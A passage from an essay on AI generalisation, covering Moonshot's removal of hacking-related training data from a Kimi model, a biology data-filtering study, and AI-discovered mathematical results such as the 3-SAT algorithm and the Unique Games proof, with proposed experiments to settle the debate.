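Even so, most of the improvement remained, which is more surprising given Moonshot's explanation of it. Maier writes that the company had noticed hacking ability rising steadily during training and traced the rise to security-related text and security tasks used in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both, and the score fell by only 9.5 points. Either the filters missed a lot, or most of the ability came from other sources.

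The obvious candidate is ordinary programming. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) notes that Moonshot kept general coding skills in the training. In the test, a model receives a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code that the model chooses. Much of that work is what any good programmer does to find a bug, such as following data through unfamiliar code, guessing where it goes wrong and running something to test the guess.

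A good deal of security material must also have stayed in. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and Moonshot didn't repeat the original pretraining, so the model retained whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about subjects such as buffer overflows. According to Maier, the cuts applied to reinforcement learning and to mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that uses more carefully chosen data.

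So the result is good evidence of near transfer, from programming in general to one specialised kind of programming. It counts against the extreme sceptical view that a model can do only what it has specifically practised. But the transfer is too near to contradict Leech's doubt that models generalise *very far*.

An experiment on biology gave nearly the opposite result. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before pretraining, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models ended up with little knowledge of the subject but did as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted later training on the subject, even with 300 million tokens of text. However, they could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt.

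Removal worked so much better in biology for at least three reasons. First, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start, so no earlier stage of training had taught the models the subject. Second, their tests depended heavily on facts, which a model can't work out from neighbouring subjects. You can't work out which laboratory first isolated a particular strain from knowing chemistry, for example. Third, writing an exploit depends much more on method, and the Kimi model still had an enormous amount of practice in closely related methods.

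The third reason is size. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, over 400 times as many as the biology models, and a larger model might be better at using related material to fill gaps. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this is true.

This contrast fits the difference between facts and methods that Ruis and colleagues found when they traced models' answers back to training documents. It also suggests the share that survives depends as much on the subject as on the model. A sceptic who picked a subject full of isolated facts would get the result they expected, as would a believer who picked one full of common methods.

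A better experiment would train a series of models, removing a broader category of text each time. The first model would lose only text about exploits, the next all text about computer security, the next all low-level programming, and the last all code. If the score stayed high until all code was removed, the ability would depend on programming in general. If it fell sharply when the computer security text was removed, the model would have needed that material. Filters always miss some text, but researchers could estimate how much this matters by putting back a known amount and measuring how much the score changes, as Hernandez and colleagues did with stray Python.

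The Kimi and biology experiments each cover a single point in time, so showing a trend would also require repeating the experiment on several generations of models. If the surviving share rose from 0.3 to 0.8 over three generations, for the same subject and filter, that would be excellent evidence that generalisation itself had improved.

### Research mathematics

The sceptical view is harder to defend in research mathematics, where contamination is hardly a concern. Leech judged the mathematical results of 2025 to be in-distribution in a broad sense, because they were new implications of existing facts and techniques. People had also steered the models a great deal. Leech added that most mathematics probably fits the same description, so by this demanding standard most mathematicians don't generalise very far either.

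The point about steering no longer holds for at least one important result, about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether a list of conditions, each like "A or B or not C", can all be true at once. With n variables there are 2^n combinations to try. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps.

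OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly

2^(n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, leaving out constants and smaller factors. The number multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work. It shrinks very slowly, from 1 at 65,536 variables to 0.75 at about 18 billion billion, using logarithms to base 2. The algorithm is therefore a breakthrough in theory that won't help anyone solve these problems in practice.

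Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens, perhaps a hundred novels' worth. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

It is less clear whether the algorithm needed new techniques. The paper's 92 references cover some unexpected subjects, including octonions (an eight-dimensional number system) and tensor rank (the smallest number of simple pieces a block of numbers can be broken into). One of them, from 2024, had already connected tensor rank with the difficulty of a different search problem. The algorithm looks like a new combination of known ideas, although a list of references is only a rough guide to how a proof works.

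The follow-up proofs support the same conclusion. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted versions meant to be simple, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a still simpler one a month later. People absorbed the idea quickly, so it can't have been very far from what they already knew. However, many good ideas look simple afterwards, and specialists had worked with this hypothesis for 27 years without finding the algorithm.

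### A new kind of code

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a bigger problem for Leech's account. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard method is as hard as solving the problem exactly. Proofs in this area often use a code, which writes down a solution redundantly so that a checker can catch mistakes by reading only a few symbols. The usual choice, the long code, records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about a value. A value with 10 options takes 2^10, or 1,024, bits.

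OpenAI's proof uses neither the long code nor its best-known alternative, the short code. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a "crazy recursive construction", and compared the result to the work of aliens.

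Her opinion matters a lot because few people know the existing codes better, and she would probably have recognised a small variation on one of them. But she sent the messages on the evening of the release, when almost nobody had understood any of the proofs. She also found the paper nearly unreadable, with many references to earlier work and no explanation of how that work could apply despite known impossibility results. Recursion is an old tool in this field, so the new code may turn out to consist of familiar parts. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code.

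Human researchers were also making progress in the same area. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours of the AI proof.

A result on matrix multiplication also seems to have needed a new approach. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in the usual way takes about n³ steps, and by 2026 people had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. OpenAI's October results included a method with an exponent of 2.25, which Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes as completely different from the methods behind the earlier record. In November, OpenAI proved that no method can do better. Aaronson writes that this proof shocked him more, because he hadn't expected any such limit to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, a famous open problem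 in computer science.

The answer surprised many of Aaronson's colleagues, who had been extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. Most researchers had also expected the opposite answer to a question about quantum computers that OpenAI settled in October. A model that mostly echoed the opinions in its training data would have tried to prove the wrong statements. These results could still have come from known techniques, but they rule out the crudest version of the sceptical view.

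The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to use as evidence. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a more general version of the hypothesis, in 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Lean confirms that each step follows from the ones before, but it can't show whether the steps contain a new idea or an enormous number of old ones.

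These results make Leech's description of 2025 look out of date for at least some of the mathematics of 2026. The 3-SAT algorithm may still fit the description, but the new code and the work on matrix multiplication probably don't. Experts need time to study them before anyone can be confident.

### Breadth or depth

A new construction within mathematics is mainly evidence of depth. DeepMind's program AlphaGo could only play Go, but it played moves that astonished experts when it beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Invention therefore doesn't require breadth. A system can go far beyond its training examples in one field if it can try things and get reliable feedback on whether they worked, which a proof checker provides in mathematics.

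Mathematics is much broader than Go, and the models' ability within it is broad as well as deep. The 372 results that OpenAI released on the same day in October included algorithms for matching items in a network, limits on quantum circuits, a theorem about the physics of two-dimensional materials and a faster way to multiply large integers. These subjects use different concepts, and a human mathematician who made major contributions to even three of them would be remarkable.

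But all 372 tasks are alike in that someone had already stated the problem precisely, and a proof either works or doesn't. Aaronson similarly writes that the people now "in the same boat" are those who cared about solving crisply stated problems. We can't tell from the results whether the same models have become better at deciding which problems matter, which is closer to the work that Ord expected to follow a lower curve.

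They also don't show how much the mathematical ability depends on mathematical training. A company could give a model years' worth of practice at proofs so that it can invent new codes, and the model might still have learned nothing that helps with medicine. To find out, the developer would have to run an experiment like Moonshot's in reverse, leaving the advanced mathematics out of training and checking whether the model got worse at anything else.

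In terms of the four meanings, the proofs are good evidence of novelty within one large subject, some evidence of breadth across its branches, and hardly any evidence of transfer.

### What would change each side's mind

Sceptics can always call a success in-distribution by defining the distribution more broadly. A new proof falls outside a distribution of known theorems, for example, but can be counted as in-distribution if the distribution is defined as mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a shell game in which people respond to each achievement by saying that nobody doubted it and that the next one will be the real test. The complaint is fair against some critics, but less so against Leech, who made a specific claim about one year's results and admitted low confidence in the numbers.

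The opposite claim can be just as hard to refute. If "general" means able to do a very wide range of tasks, without specifying how wide, no particular failure is evidence against the claim. A model that can't load a dishwasher would still count as general because it can do so many other things.

Both sides could agree on a test in advance. For example, a company could choose ten subjects, exclude them from all training after pretraining, and publish each new generation's scores on them. If Leech is right, these scores would fall further and further behind those on the subjects the company trained on. If they kept pace for several generations, and the pretraining data for the ten subjects hadn't grown, the sceptics should accept that generalisation has improved. This test would be far cheaper than pretraining a second model without the subjects, but it wouldn't show how much the models had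 learned from ordinary text.

Another test would give an old base model the newest post-training data and a new base model the old data. If the old model with the new data did nearly as well as a current product on a wide range of work, including tasks the data didn't cover, then better data would explain most of the progress. That would count against the view that the models themselves have become better at generalising. If the new base model did much better than the old one with exactly the same data, particularly on tasks the data didn't cover, that would be strong evidence against Leech's account.

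Testing Gonzalez's claim about uses that nobody imagined requires looking at how models do on requests that resemble nothing in their training. If models fail at these far more often than at familiar requests, and the gap doesn't shrink from one generation to the next, then they are broad but not general in the stronger sense.

In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 4 November 2026), Fortnow makes the testable prediction that settling P versus NP will need new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. His record gives some reason for caution, because in 2022 he thought it would be a long time before AI could fill in the details of his informal proofs, and in less than five years it was finding proofs itself. Within three weeks of the new prediction, OpenAI and Anthropic had both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Whether P equals NP is still open,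 and many researchers expect that question to be considerably harder.
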